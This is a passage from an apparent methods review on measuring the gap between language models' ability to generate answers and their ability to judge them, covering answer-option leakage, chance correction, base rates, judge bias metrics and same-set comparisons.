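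Raman and colleagues call this remainder exploitation, but a model that was better at checking answers than finding them would show the same advantage. They also subtracted what models could achieve with the options alone, and all but one of the models still benefited from seeing the options alongside the question. So the models do not just ignore the question, but the test cannot distinguish real checking, such as working backwards from the options, from the use of clues that help only in combination with the question.

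### Controls

The simplest control is to report each model's selection score alongside its score when it sees only the options, without the question. Researchers should not subtract one from the other, since a model may not use the same clues when it sees the question. If the options-only score is close to chance, clues in the options alone are unlikely to explain a large gap between selection and generation. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho et al., 2026) proposes a related measure that isolates how much the question itself shifts the probability a model gives to each option.

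*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, adds a check on how a model chose the right option without seeing the question. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. The toolkit flags a question only if models answer correctly from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the real one.

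Researchers can also filter the options. *EgoTools* (2026), a benchmark about tool use in first-person videos, used automatic checks for near-duplicate options, words shared between question and answer, and right answers that tended to be longer or shorter than the wrong ones. For TruthfulQA, *Judging by the Cover* describes repeatedly removing the answer pair that most helps the six-feature classifier, then retraining the classifier. This left 476 of 790 pairs, cut the classifier's accuracy from 68.9% to 52.2%, and largely preserved the ranking of 14 models. But the procedure targets only those six features, so other clues may remain.

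Filtering with one model may not protect against a stronger one. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options, in random order, for 11,990 questions from the Ukrainian exam. Haiku answered each question eight times, and Ovcharov discarded those it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, also from the options alone. Preferences for particular answer letters explained almost none of their advantage, and Ovcharov found no evidence that they were recalling the published exam. Rewriting the distractors instead of filtering lowered accuracy to 16.8%, but a score below chance means the options still contain a clue, because a model could learn to avoid those that look right.

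Every model tested therefore needs its own baseline on the final set of questions. Some formats avoid the problem. Ovcharov found no leakage in LEXam, a law benchmark whose options, such as "i and iii", refer only to statements in the question.

Another control is to let the model reason before it sees the options and then ask for a single letter. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores were a good proxy for free-form performance under this condition. This control works less well for models whose reasoning cannot be turned off, because they can resume reasoning once the options appear. Replacing one option with "none of the above" makes it riskier to answer by elimination, but it can also add a new clue. When reasoning models saw only the options, they chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was correct 25% of the time.

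Showing candidates one at a time removes clues that depend on comparison, such as one answer being the odd one out, but not clues within a single answer. The six features in *Judging by the Cover* apply to individual answers. On HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting invented answers, they rank a random true answer above a random invented one 97% of the time, mostly because of length. Two of the models in *Artifacts or Abduction*, Mixtral and Phi-2, even did better on HellaSwag when they judged each ending alone, without the question, than when they saw all four together. Verification tests therefore also need a baseline in which the judge sees each candidate without the question.

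## Chance levels, class balance and the tendency to say yes

A model that guesses at random will pick the right option out of four 25% of the time. It will also get 50% of its verdicts right in a verification test where half of the candidate answers are correct. But it will almost never produce a correct answer when it has to generate one. Subtracting its raw generation score from its raw judging score would therefore give a gap of about +25 or +50 points, even though the model can't do either task.

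### Correcting for guesses

The usual remedy is to rescale each score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect performance gives 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

Suppose a model scores 60% at generation, 70% at four-way selection and 80% at verification on a balanced set. The raw selection and verification scores are 10 and 20 points higher than the generation score. Correcting for chance gives (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60% for selection and (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 60% for verification, so both gaps disappear.

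The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If it knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives the correction. Partial knowledge breaks this assumption. A model that can always rule out two of four options, but can't choose between the other two, scores 50%. The correction turns this into 33%, although the model doesn't know any of the answers. A model that tends to choose a popular misconception can score below chance, which makes its corrected score negative. Generation also has a chance level above zero when there are few possible answers, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 10.

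The correction can change the sign of the gap because it lowers any imperfect judging score but barely changes the generation score. In an earlier example, a model answered 70% of questions correctly and had a balanced accuracy of 76.25% in judging when half of the wrong answers were hard to spot. Its gap is +6.25 points before correction and −17.5 points after. A positive gap is much better evidence that judging is easier than generating if it remains positive after the correction.

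When right and wrong candidates are not equally common, a judge can be right more than half the time without reading any answers. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a judge that always gives the more common verdict. If 10% of the candidates are wrong, always saying "yes" scores 90%, so a judge needs accuracy above 90% to get a positive score. This baseline assumes that a judge that ignores the answers still knows which verdict is more common, but a model that sees one candidate at a time usually doesn't know this.

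Davidson and colleagues also subtract the baseline without rescaling the result, so the maximum verification score is 50 points on a balanced set and 10 points when 90% of the candidates are correct. On a balanced set, a perfect model would get 100 points for generation and 50 for verification. The adjusted score shows whether a verifier is useful, but it needs rescaling before anyone subtracts a generation score from it.

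### How the base rate changes accuracy

A judge's accuracy is a weighted average of its TPR and TNR:

accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × TNR.

The table applies this to a judge that accepts 96% of correct answers and rejects 25% of wrong ones.

| Candidates that are correct | Judge's accuracy | Always saying "yes" | Margin over the commoner verdict | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
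| 80% | 81.8% | 80% | +1.8 points | 60.5% |
| 50% | 60.5% | 50% | +10.5 points | 60.5% |
| 20% | 39.2% | 20% | −40.8 points | 60.5% |

The judge is identical in all three rows, but its accuracy falls by more than half. At a base rate of 80%, it is barely more accurate than a judge that accepts everything. Above about 86%, it is less accurate, because it rejects more correct answers than wrong ones.

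When a model judges its own answers, the base rate of correct answers is its generation accuracy. Suppose two models both accept 96% of correct answers (TPR) and reject 25% of incorrect ones (TNR). If one answers 90% of questions correctly and the other 40%, their accuracies when judging their own answers are 88.9% and 53.4%. The stronger generator looks like a far better judge, although both judge equally well.

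The gap, which is the judging score minus the generation score, is distorted in the opposite direction: it is −1.1 points for the stronger generator and +13.4 for the weaker one. A model that accepts all its own answers has a judging score equal to its generation score, so its gap is always zero. A model that answers 20% of questions correctly and judges by tossing a coin has a gap of +30 points. Davidson and colleagues' formula for self-judging would also give +30, because it subtracts the generation score but not the score of a judge that ignores the answers. Weaker models may therefore appear to have larger gaps because of how the gap is calculated.

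### Do judges lean towards "yes"?

The rates in the table come from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which studied feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote the feedback, and the same models then classified each piece as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback, and more than a quarter of the invalid items were not rejected by any model.

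Accuracy did not reveal this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would be right 90.7% of the time here, whereas always answering "valid" would be right 92.5% of the time.

A low TNR doesn't prove that a judge prefers to say "yes". If a wrong answer looks right, a judge with no preference will accept it too, and the mistakes of capable models are often hard to spot. The prompt may also have contributed to the low TNR, since it included a worked example whose first verdict was "valid". The judges also failed to return a usable verdict for 9.7% of the items.

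In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance when most candidates were failures. They showed verifiers about 1,300 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites and desktop computers. Across 14 model configurations, the TPR ranged from 80% to 96% and the TNR from 34% to 78%. GPT-5 had the most balanced rates, with a TPR of 86% and a TNR of 78%. On the desktop tasks, where only 22% of attempts had succeeded, the baseline verifier had a TPR of 97% and a TNR of 63%. Its accuracy was 71%, below the 78% it would have scored by calling every attempt a failure.

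Andrade and colleagues also showed that the verifiers could detect some of the failures they had wrongly accepted. They asked each model to describe what a successful attempt should look like before it saw the actual attempt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised the TNR from 55% to 76% and lowered the TPR from 94% to 88%. Removing "partial success" as a third verdict, which left only success and failure, also lowered the baseline verifier's TNR on the web tasks from 47% to 36%, while its TPR stayed at 90%.

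*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a judge's bias can be changed. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi kept the answers fixed and changed only the examples in the judge's prompt. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, checked answers to questions about videos against reference answers. Its prompt contained four worked examples, of which one, two or three had the verdict "yes". Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

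On the NExT-QA dataset, 56.5% of the answers were accepted under the human-based labels. The TPR, TNR and balanced accuracy below are calculated from Ahmad and colleagues' counts of wrong verdicts.

| "Yes" and "no" examples | Answers accepted | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 58.0% | 73% | 62% | 68% |
| 2 and 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 63% | 54% | 58% |
| 2 and 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 68% | 62% | 65% |
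| 3 and 1 | 86.0% | 94% | 24% | 59% |

With three "yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points higher than the rate in the human-based labels on one dataset and 19.5 points higher on the other, MSVD-QA. An equal skew towards "no" did not lower acceptance on either dataset. Compared with the first balanced set, the "yes"-heavy set raised the TPR by 31 points and lowered the TNR by 30. The judge accepted answers more readily, but its balanced accuracy, which measures how well it told right answers from wrong ones, barely changed.

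The evidence for the asymmetry is weaker than the evidence for the increase. Ahmad and colleagues tested one small judge with one set of examples skewed in each direction, and the "yes"-heavy set also had a different mix of question types. In a version with a single example, "yes" examples again produced higher acceptance than "no" examples, by 5 and 7 points, but there were only two sets of each kind. They suggest that the judge already leaned towards "yes", which the "no" examples had to overcome. However, with balanced examples, the judge's acceptance rate was slightly below the human-based rate in three of four cases.

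Language models can also lean towards "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. Braun gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options (such as "valid" or "void") and then as a yes/no question (such as "Is this clause valid?"). In English, all five models chose the second option 31% to 203% more often when it was worded as "no". The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

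Braun concluded that the models preferred the word "no", because they also seemed to overuse it when asked whether they disagreed that the clause was valid. But "no" to that question means that the clause is valid, and all five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen "valid" (or its equivalent) from the two options. The counts are consistent with a tendency to reject the statement, whether that requires a "yes" or a "no". They are also consistent with a preference for the first option in the original question, which would have no effect when the question didn't list options. Either way, the English results do not show a general tendency to agree.

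The direction and strength of the bias therefore depend on the model, the task and the prompt. They can also change with the amount of reasoning. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, more reasoning made GPT-5.4 more likely to accept both true and false statements, with little change in its overall verification score.

### Separating bias from ability

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about two judges depending on the metric they use. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, and the lowest TPR, 83.8%. The table compares it with a judge that has a more typical TNR of 25% and TPR of 96%, using the experiment's base rate of 92.5%.

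| Metric | Typical judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.7% | 81.5% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.5% | 68.7% |
| Youden's J | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.08 | 1.07 |

The typical judge scores much higher than Gemini on accuracy, Gemini scores higher on balanced accuracy and Youden's J, and the two are nearly tied on κ and d′.

**Accuracy and F1.** Accuracy depends on the judge's ability, its bias towards accepting or rejecting answers, and the base rate of correct answers. The F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of accepted answers that are correct, has the same problem and also doesn't count correctly rejected answers. On Jain and colleagues' data, a judge that accepted every answer would have an F1 score of 96%.

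**Balanced accuracy and Youden's J.** Youden's J is TPR + TNR − 1. This is balanced accuracy rescaled so that a judge that ignores the answers scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. Neither measure depends on the base rate, as long as the answers stay equally hard to judge.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that J also determines how much a judge shrinks differences between generators. If a generator's true accuracy is x, the judge accepts a share TPR × x + (1 − TNR) × (1 − x) of its answers. Acceptance therefore rises by J points for every point that x rises. The typical judge would accept 87.6% of answers from a generator that is right 60% of the time and 91.8% from one that is right 80% of the time, so a difference of 20 points would look like one of 4.2.

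Collot and colleagues then simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75% of them, balanced accuracy identified the judge that best ranked a set of models, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. These percentages may not apply to real judges, because the simulation drew both error rates at random, which made about half of the simulated judges worse than chance. The argument also requires each judge to have the same TPR and TNR for every generator, but Zhou and colleagues found that the TNR falls as generators get stronger.

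Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the error rates on the two classes. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, only 8.3% of responses violated a safety policy. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The first judge scores higher on balanced accuracy, but the second scores higher on accuracy. Which judge is better in practice depends on how serious a missed violation is compared with a false alarm.

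Whether J separates bias from ability depends on how a judge reaches its verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used a simple model in which a judge gives the right verdict with probability k and otherwise says "correct" with probability g. Its TPR is then k + (1 − k)g and its TNR is k + (1 − k)(1 − g). Adding these and subtracting 1 gives J = k, so in this model J measures ability and does not depend on g.

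Thakur and colleagues applied this model to judges that compared trivia answers with reference answers. For most judges, g was well above 0.5, including 0.99 for Llama-2 70B. The judges are now obsolete, but two of them show why g should be reported separately. Mistral 7B and JudgeLM 7B had almost the same ability (0.70 and 0.68) and agreement with humans, but when they did not reach the right verdict by ability, Mistral marked the answer correct 87% of the time and JudgeLM 19%.

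**Sensitivity and criterion.** Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, assumes instead that a judge forms a graded impression of each answer and accepts those above a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width,

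d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the values below it.

On this account, J does not fully remove bias. If the typical judge moved its threshold to the neutral point, its TPR and TNR would both be about 70%, and its balanced accuracy would rise from 60.5% to 70% with no gain in ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates give almost the same d′ as the typical judge's, so its advantage in balanced accuracy could come entirely from a stricter threshold. Determining which account is right requires the judge's TPR and TNR at several thresholds, since a single pair of rates is not enough.

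Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used signal detection to study judges that became too strict. Five models judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke one. When a recommendation broke a criterion, the restaurant reviews shown to the judge always included the evidence. They varied the accompanying account of how the recommendation had been checked, and whether each review was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described. Across all judges, detection of bad recommendations stayed above 99%. But as the account became more detailed, the share of good recommendations rejected by the most susceptible judge rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling the reviews made these wrongful rejections much rarer but did not eliminate them. The effect occurred mainly in the three open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed.

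Assuming the susceptible judge caught every bad recommendation, its balanced accuracy fell from 71% to 52%, which looks like an almost complete loss of ability. Chen and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a stricter threshold. However, the experiment cannot establish that ability stayed constant, because when a judge misses almost no errors, one or two extra misses would change d′ considerably.

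The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses at random would score 50% on average. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every threshold. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate or on where the judge sets its threshold, and it doesn't require the scores to follow bell curves. Of the measures here, it separates bias from ability with the fewest assumptions.

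But the AUC requires a graded score, such as the probability the judge assigns to "yes", and many judges return only a verdict. It also doesn't describe the verdicts, since a judge can rank answers well and still accept all of them. If researchers pool answers to different questions, a judge's AUC can exceed 50% just because it gives higher scores to answers to easy questions, which are more often right. The AUC also depends on how the model is run. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, would shift only the criterion. Across 168,000 trials with three models, raising the temperature both shifted the criterion and increased the AUC.

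Cohen's κ has the same form as the usual chance correction, but it estimates chance from how often each verdict appears in the judge's output and in the reference labels, so it depends on the base rate. For the typical judge, κ is 0.27 when 80% of candidates are correct, 0.21 at 50% and 0.10 at 20%. A judge with a TPR and TNR of 90% has a κ of 0.80 on a balanced set but 0.43 when 95% of candidates are correct.

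When one label dominates, the agreement expected by chance approaches the observed agreement and κ can fall sharply, as *AdversaBench* (2026) explains for yes/no verdicts. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which graded summaries of court judgments on several scales, one κ was −0.11 although the raters agreed exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. The difference between raw agreement and κ, which *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses to show how far raw agreement overstates a judge's ability, also depends on the share of candidates that are correct. For the typical judge, the difference is 55 points when that share is 80% and 29 points when it is 20%.

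Some substitutes for κ give a positive score to a judge that accepts every answer when most answers are correct. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports two of them, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, for human labels that were skewed by design. Both stay high when raters mostly agree, which can be reasonable for checking whether people label consistently but makes them unsuitable for testing a judge against known answers. If 80% of candidates are correct, a judge that accepts everything gets a PABAK of 0.60 and an AC1 of 0.76, but a κ of 0.

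Thakur and colleagues switched from κ to Scott's π, which estimates chance from the pooled verdicts of both raters. Cohen's κ treats a difference in how often the raters say "yes" as part of chance, whereas the same difference lowers the judge's π. The judge that accepts everything has a π of −0.11 in the same example. In Thakur and colleagues' experiment, judges with more than 90% raw agreement could still misstate a model's score by over 10 points, while those with a π above 0.80 stayed within about 5. But π still combines bias and ability in one number, and it changes with the base rate.

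The most useful figures to publish when comparing generation with judging are the TPR, the TNR and the base rate. Readers can use them to calculate every other measure in this section except the AUC, and what the judge's accuracy would be at a different base rate.

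## Scoring both skills on the same set of answers

Researchers usually score generation and judging on different scales, so chance levels and base rates distort the gap between the two scores. They can avoid this by scoring both skills on the same answers. The model answers each question several times, then sees all the answers together and picks the one it judges best. The generation score is the score of one of these answers drawn at random, and the judging score is the score of the answer the model picks.

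Suppose one of a model's four answers to a question is right. An answer drawn at random is right 25% of the time, and so is a judge that guesses. Guessing therefore gives a gap of zero between the generation and judging scores, without any correction for chance. Both scores must lie between those of the worst and best answers. The wrong answers are also the model's own mistakes, not distractors that someone wrote for the test.

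This comparison is stricter than one that includes the reference answer among the candidates. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models produce historically plausible text, paired models' own low-scoring answers with the true ones. All the reasoning models could reject their own answers, which may mean that models have become better at judging relative to generating since West and colleagues' experiment. But the models did not write the true answers and could have recognized them by their style, so the result does not establish that these models can find the best of their own attempts.

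### The 2024 experiment

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, ran the same-set comparison on 14 models, all now obsolete. They tested five base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the five chat versions of those models, Phi-3-mini, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each model wrote four answers per question at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the answers vary, and then chose one at a temperature of 0. The gap was

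DG-DIFF = S_disc − S_gen,

where S_disc is the average score of the chosen answers and S_gen the average score of the randomly drawn ones.

| Task | Questions | Models with a positive / zero / negative gap | Range of gaps | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 1,319 | 7 / 1 / 6 | −5.9 to +2.2 | −0.76 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 17,944 | 8 / 1 / 5 | −16.9 to +3.2 | −0.99 |
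| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 8 / 0 / 6 | −4.7 to +2.1 | +0.06 |
| MT-Bench (following instructions, scored 0–10) | 160 | 5 / 0 / 8 | −0.51 to +0.19 | −0.06 |

For each model and task, Jiang and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that judging is no better than generating. They used McNemar's test, which compares paired right-or-wrong outcomes, for the first three tasks and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for MT-Bench. They reported that they could not reject the hypothesis at the 5% level in 54 of 56 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama-2 70B (+3.2 points) and GPT-3.5-turbo (+2.1), both on TriviaQA. They did not run GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench, because GPT-4 was marking the answers, but they included it in the total, so the correct count is 53 of 55.

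Changing the judging prompt made little difference. Jiang and colleagues gave the Llama-2 chat models two or three times as many worked examples, added explanations to the examples and reworded the instructions, but judging scores mostly stayed only slightly above generation scores, or below them. Replacing the wrong answers to TriviaQA questions with right answers to other questions had a much larger effect, raising judging scores far above generation scores. Easy distractors again inflated the judging scores, which is why the control needs wrong answers that the model itself generated.

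Two older models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, had gaps of +4.2 to +6.0 points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, whereas the other models learned to predict the next word. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-word training may favour generation, but acknowledge that the models also differ in training data.

### Why the result does not establish equality

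A test may fail to reject "judging is not better" because it had too few questions to detect an advantage. Suppose the random answer and the chosen answer differ in correctness on 20% of the 817 TruthfulQA questions. A gap would have to reach about 2.6 points to be significant, and the test would miss a true gap of that size half the time. GPT-4-turbo's gap was +1.7 points. On the same assumption, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to +4.8, so it is compatible with either no advantage or a useful one. To argue that the two skills are equal, researchers would need to choose the largest difference they consider negligible and show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero.

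Some of the reported p-values are also too large for the stated number of questions. Llama-2 13B gained 1.4 points on TriviaQA, or about 250 more right answers on 17,944 questions, with a p-value of 0.07. McNemar's test divides the net gain by the square root of the number of questions on which the two outcomes differ. Even if they differed on every question, the p-value would be about 0.03. If they differed on 20% of questions, all five TriviaQA gains of at least 1.1 points would be highly significant. The tests may have used a smaller sample, but the count of 53 non-significant results is unreliable either way.

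Testing each combination separately also hides a pattern. Four of the strongest models (Llama-3 70B, its chat version, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo) had positive gaps in 14 of their 15 comparisons. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, at least 14 would be positive about once in 2,000 times. That figure overstates the evidence, because the models answered the same questions and Jiang and colleagues singled them out after seeing the results. They noted the trend but considered the gaps too small to overturn their conclusion.

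When a model's verdict did not name one of its four answers, Jiang and colleagues scored the verdict as if it had picked the worst one. They considered this lenient, since an unreadable answer scores zero in generation. But a neutral rule would have used the average score of the four, so their rule lowered the judging score whenever the answers differed in quality.

Llama-2 7B had the largest deficit in the experiment, 16.9 points on TriviaQA, where it scored 37.1% on generation and 20.2% on judging. Of its verdicts, 25.8% were unreadable. If the affected questions were typical, neutral scoring would have recovered at most 9.6 points (25.8% of 37.1), so the scoring rule could explain over half of the deficit but not all of it. Asking the model to repeat its chosen answer instead of giving a number raised the judging score to 29.3%, although slightly more verdicts were unreadable. Much of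 the deficit therefore depended on how the model had to reply. Excluding this result changes the average gap on TriviaQA from −0.99 to +0.23.

For six models, the MT-Bench scores in the preprint are 0.7 to 2 points higher than those in the version that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published at the AAAI conference. The gaps and p-values are identical in both versions, so at least one set of scores must be wrong.

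### Questions that no judge can change

If all of a model's answers to a question are right, any choice is right, and if all are wrong, any choice is wrong. Only mixed questions, which have both right and wrong answers, can contribute to the gap. It equals

m × (s − r),

where m is the share of questions that are mixed, s is the judge's success rate on them, and r is the average share of right answers in those sets.

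Suppose that 60% of questions have only right answers, 20% have only wrong answers and 20% have an even mixture. A randomly drawn answer is right on the first 60% and on half of the mixed questions, so the generation score is 70%. A perfect judge scores 80%, and a judge that picks a right answer on three quarters of the mixed questions scores 75%. The second judge beats chance by 25 points on the mixed questions, the only ones where its choice matters, but its overall score is only 5 points above the generation score.

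This dilution makes gaps hard to compare across models. GPT-4-turbo scored 93.6% on GSM8K when generating, so even a perfect judge could have gained at most 6.4 points. A weaker model with more varied answers leaves more room for improvement. The Flan models' larger gaps could therefore partly reflect a larger share of mixed questions. Jiang and colleagues did not report that share.

Researchers should report results for the mixed questions separately, along with m, s and r. Excluding only the questions with no right answer is not enough. *GRACE* (2026), a system for answering questions about tables of data, generates several analyses and selects one. When at least one was correct, it selected a correct one 86.3% of the time. But sets had an average of 3.66 usable candidates, of which 2.32 were correct, and only 78% of sets had any correct candidates. If the sets with a correct candidate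 were of typical size, choosing at random from each would have been right about 82% of the time.

In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) gave Qwen3-4B sets of four solutions to 60 competition maths problems and separated the results by whether a set had no right answer, exactly one, or at least two. A perfect selector would score 0% on the sets with none and 100% on the others.

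Qwen3-4B could also write a new answer, and it got 15.5% right when all four candidates were wrong. It got 27.7% right when it solved the problems afresh without seeing the candidates, so the 15.5% need not reflect skilful judging. A same-set comparison must therefore require the judge to return one of the candidates. Otherwise, solving the problem again counts as judging, and the two skills no longer have the same maximum score.

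Farmanfarmaian also tested a simple vote, which returns the most common answer. The vote was right 96.0% of the time when at least two candidates were right, but 15.6% of the time when only one was. A judge that sees all the candidates together could therefore beat a random draw just by picking the most common answer. Researchers should report the vote's score as a second baseline, especially on questions where the right answer is in the minority.

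*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) measured how much a judge could improve on the majority-vote baseline. The study took 16 responses per question from three open reasoning models on 150 competition maths questions. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one response was right in 87.7%, so perfect selection would add only 9.3 percentage points.

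They also counted separately how many wrong voted answers a method corrected and how many right ones it made wrong. One rule replaced the voted answer when at least five of eight model-written programs agreed on a different one. Per 100 cases, it corrected 2.81 errors and introduced 0.67. Requiring six programs to agree corrected 2.59 and introduced none. The net gains were similar, at 2.15 and 2.59 points.

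### Verifier gain and filtering within a question

A same-set comparison can also use verification. The judge accepts or rejects the answers one at a time, and the researcher compares the accuracy of the accepted answers with that of all the answers. Lu and colleagues call the difference verifier gain.

If the generator's accuracy is p, the gain equals

p × (1 − p) × J / A,

where J is Youden's J (TPR + TNR − 1) and A is the share of answers that the judge accepts. The gain shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%. The table compares it with the gap between judging and generation scores for a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 50%, and so a balanced accuracy of 70%.

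| Generator's accuracy | Accuracy of accepted answers | Verifier gain | Balanced accuracy minus generator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43.5% | +13.5 points | +40 points |
| 70% | 80.8% | +10.8 points | 0 points |
| 95% | 97.2% | +2.2 points | −25 points |

Verifier gain pools the answers to all questions, so a judge can raise it by recognising which questions are easy. Suppose a model always gets the easy half of the questions right and the hard half wrong. A judge that accepts every answer to the easy questions and none to the hard ones has a verifier gain of +50 points, but having the model retry the hard questions would still produce no right answers.

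Lu and colleagues interpret the gain as the improvement from resampling until the judge accepts an answer, which assumes that the generator sometimes succeeds. They tested this interpretation on 144 pairings of generator and judge, with up to ten attempts per question. The gain predicted the actual improvement better as they allowed more attempts. This supports using the gain to rank pairings, but its size can still overstate the improvement on problems that the generator never solves.

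*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by filtering within each question. Its gap is the average of b_i − a_i over all questions, where a_i is the share of answers to question i that are right before filtering and b_i is the share afterwards. The judge that only recognises easy questions gets a gap of zero. On a question where half the answers are right, the judge in the table would raise accuracy from 50% to 64.3%. If 20% of questions were like this and the rest had answers that were all right or all wrong, the gap would be +2.9 points, so the unmixed questions would still dilute it.

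Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap, which divides each question's improvement by the largest improvement possible, 1 − a_i. On GSM8K, Qwen-1.5 4B and Qwen-2 72B had similar ordinary gaps of about 2.4 and 2.5 points, but their relative gaps were 8% and 20% because the larger model already answered 82% of the questions correctly and had less room to improve. With some judging methods, the relative gap rose steadily with training compute, while the ordinary gap had no clear trend.

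The experiment used 128 answers per question and one verdict per answer. On GSM8K, 20 of 21 models had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a yes-or-no verdict, but no gap exceeded 4.1 points. Five of the base models also appear in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

| Base model | Gap when choosing one of 4 answers (Jiang and colleagues) | Gap when filtering 128 answers (Song and colleagues) |
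|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Llama-2 70B | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | −3.6 | +2.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | +1.1 | +3.9 |

All five gaps are higher under filtering. The experiments used different prompts, and choosing one of four answers is a different task from judging them one at a time, so the comparison cannot identify the cause of the increase. But it suggests that Jiang and colleagues' GSM8K results showed no advantage partly because of the format. The advantage is small in both experiments.

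Song and colleagues found larger differences between tasks. On 288 small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 9% to 26% but did not help the smaller Qwen-2 models. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, gaps were close to zero even for the largest models. Song and colleagues argue that checking a fact requires the same knowledge as stating it. However, they tested facts only with immediate verdicts, which on GSM8K were less reliable than verdicts given after reasoning.

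Davidson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about facts, since their models could verify newly taught facts before they could state them. The two results may be compatible, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer, whereas a same-set comparison includes it only if the model produces it. The control therefore measures whether judging can improve on the model's own answers, which is what matters for self-improvement, but it can miss a model's ability to recognise right answers that it never produces.

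### Conflicting definitions of the gap

Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers use "generation–verification gap" for at least three phenomena: recognising facts a model cannot recall, checking solutions that are hard to compute, and appreciating work it could not have created. Researchers also calculate the gap in different ways, and one definition reverses its meaning.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as Pass@K minus the success rate. Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of K answers is right, and the success rate is the share for which the judge selects a right one. A large gap therefore means that the judge is failing to select right answers that are available, whereas for Jiang and Song and their colleagues it means that judging is helping.

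In the earlier example, where 20% of questions are evenly mixed, the two definitions give these values:

| Judge | Success rate | Gain over a random answer | Shortfall from the best available answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 70% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Right on three quarters of mixed questions | 75% | +5 points | 5 points |
| Perfect | 80% | +10 points | 0 points |

For a fixed set of answers, the judge's success rate and the shortfall add up to Pass@K, so a better judge raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The shortfall also depends on how many answers the model gives. Extra attempts can raise Pass@K but not lower it, and the shortfall grows if Pass@K rises more than the judge's success rate.

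## Judging one's own errors and other models' errors

In a same-set comparison, the model judges its own wrong answers, which are not a typical sample of wrong answers. Some are slips that the model may detect when judging. Others come from a learned error, such as treating Sydney as the capital of Australia. If the same error recurs when the model judges, it will accept the answer. Its judging score can therefore be much lower on its own wrong answers than on those of a model with different learned errors.

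### Why models repeat their errors

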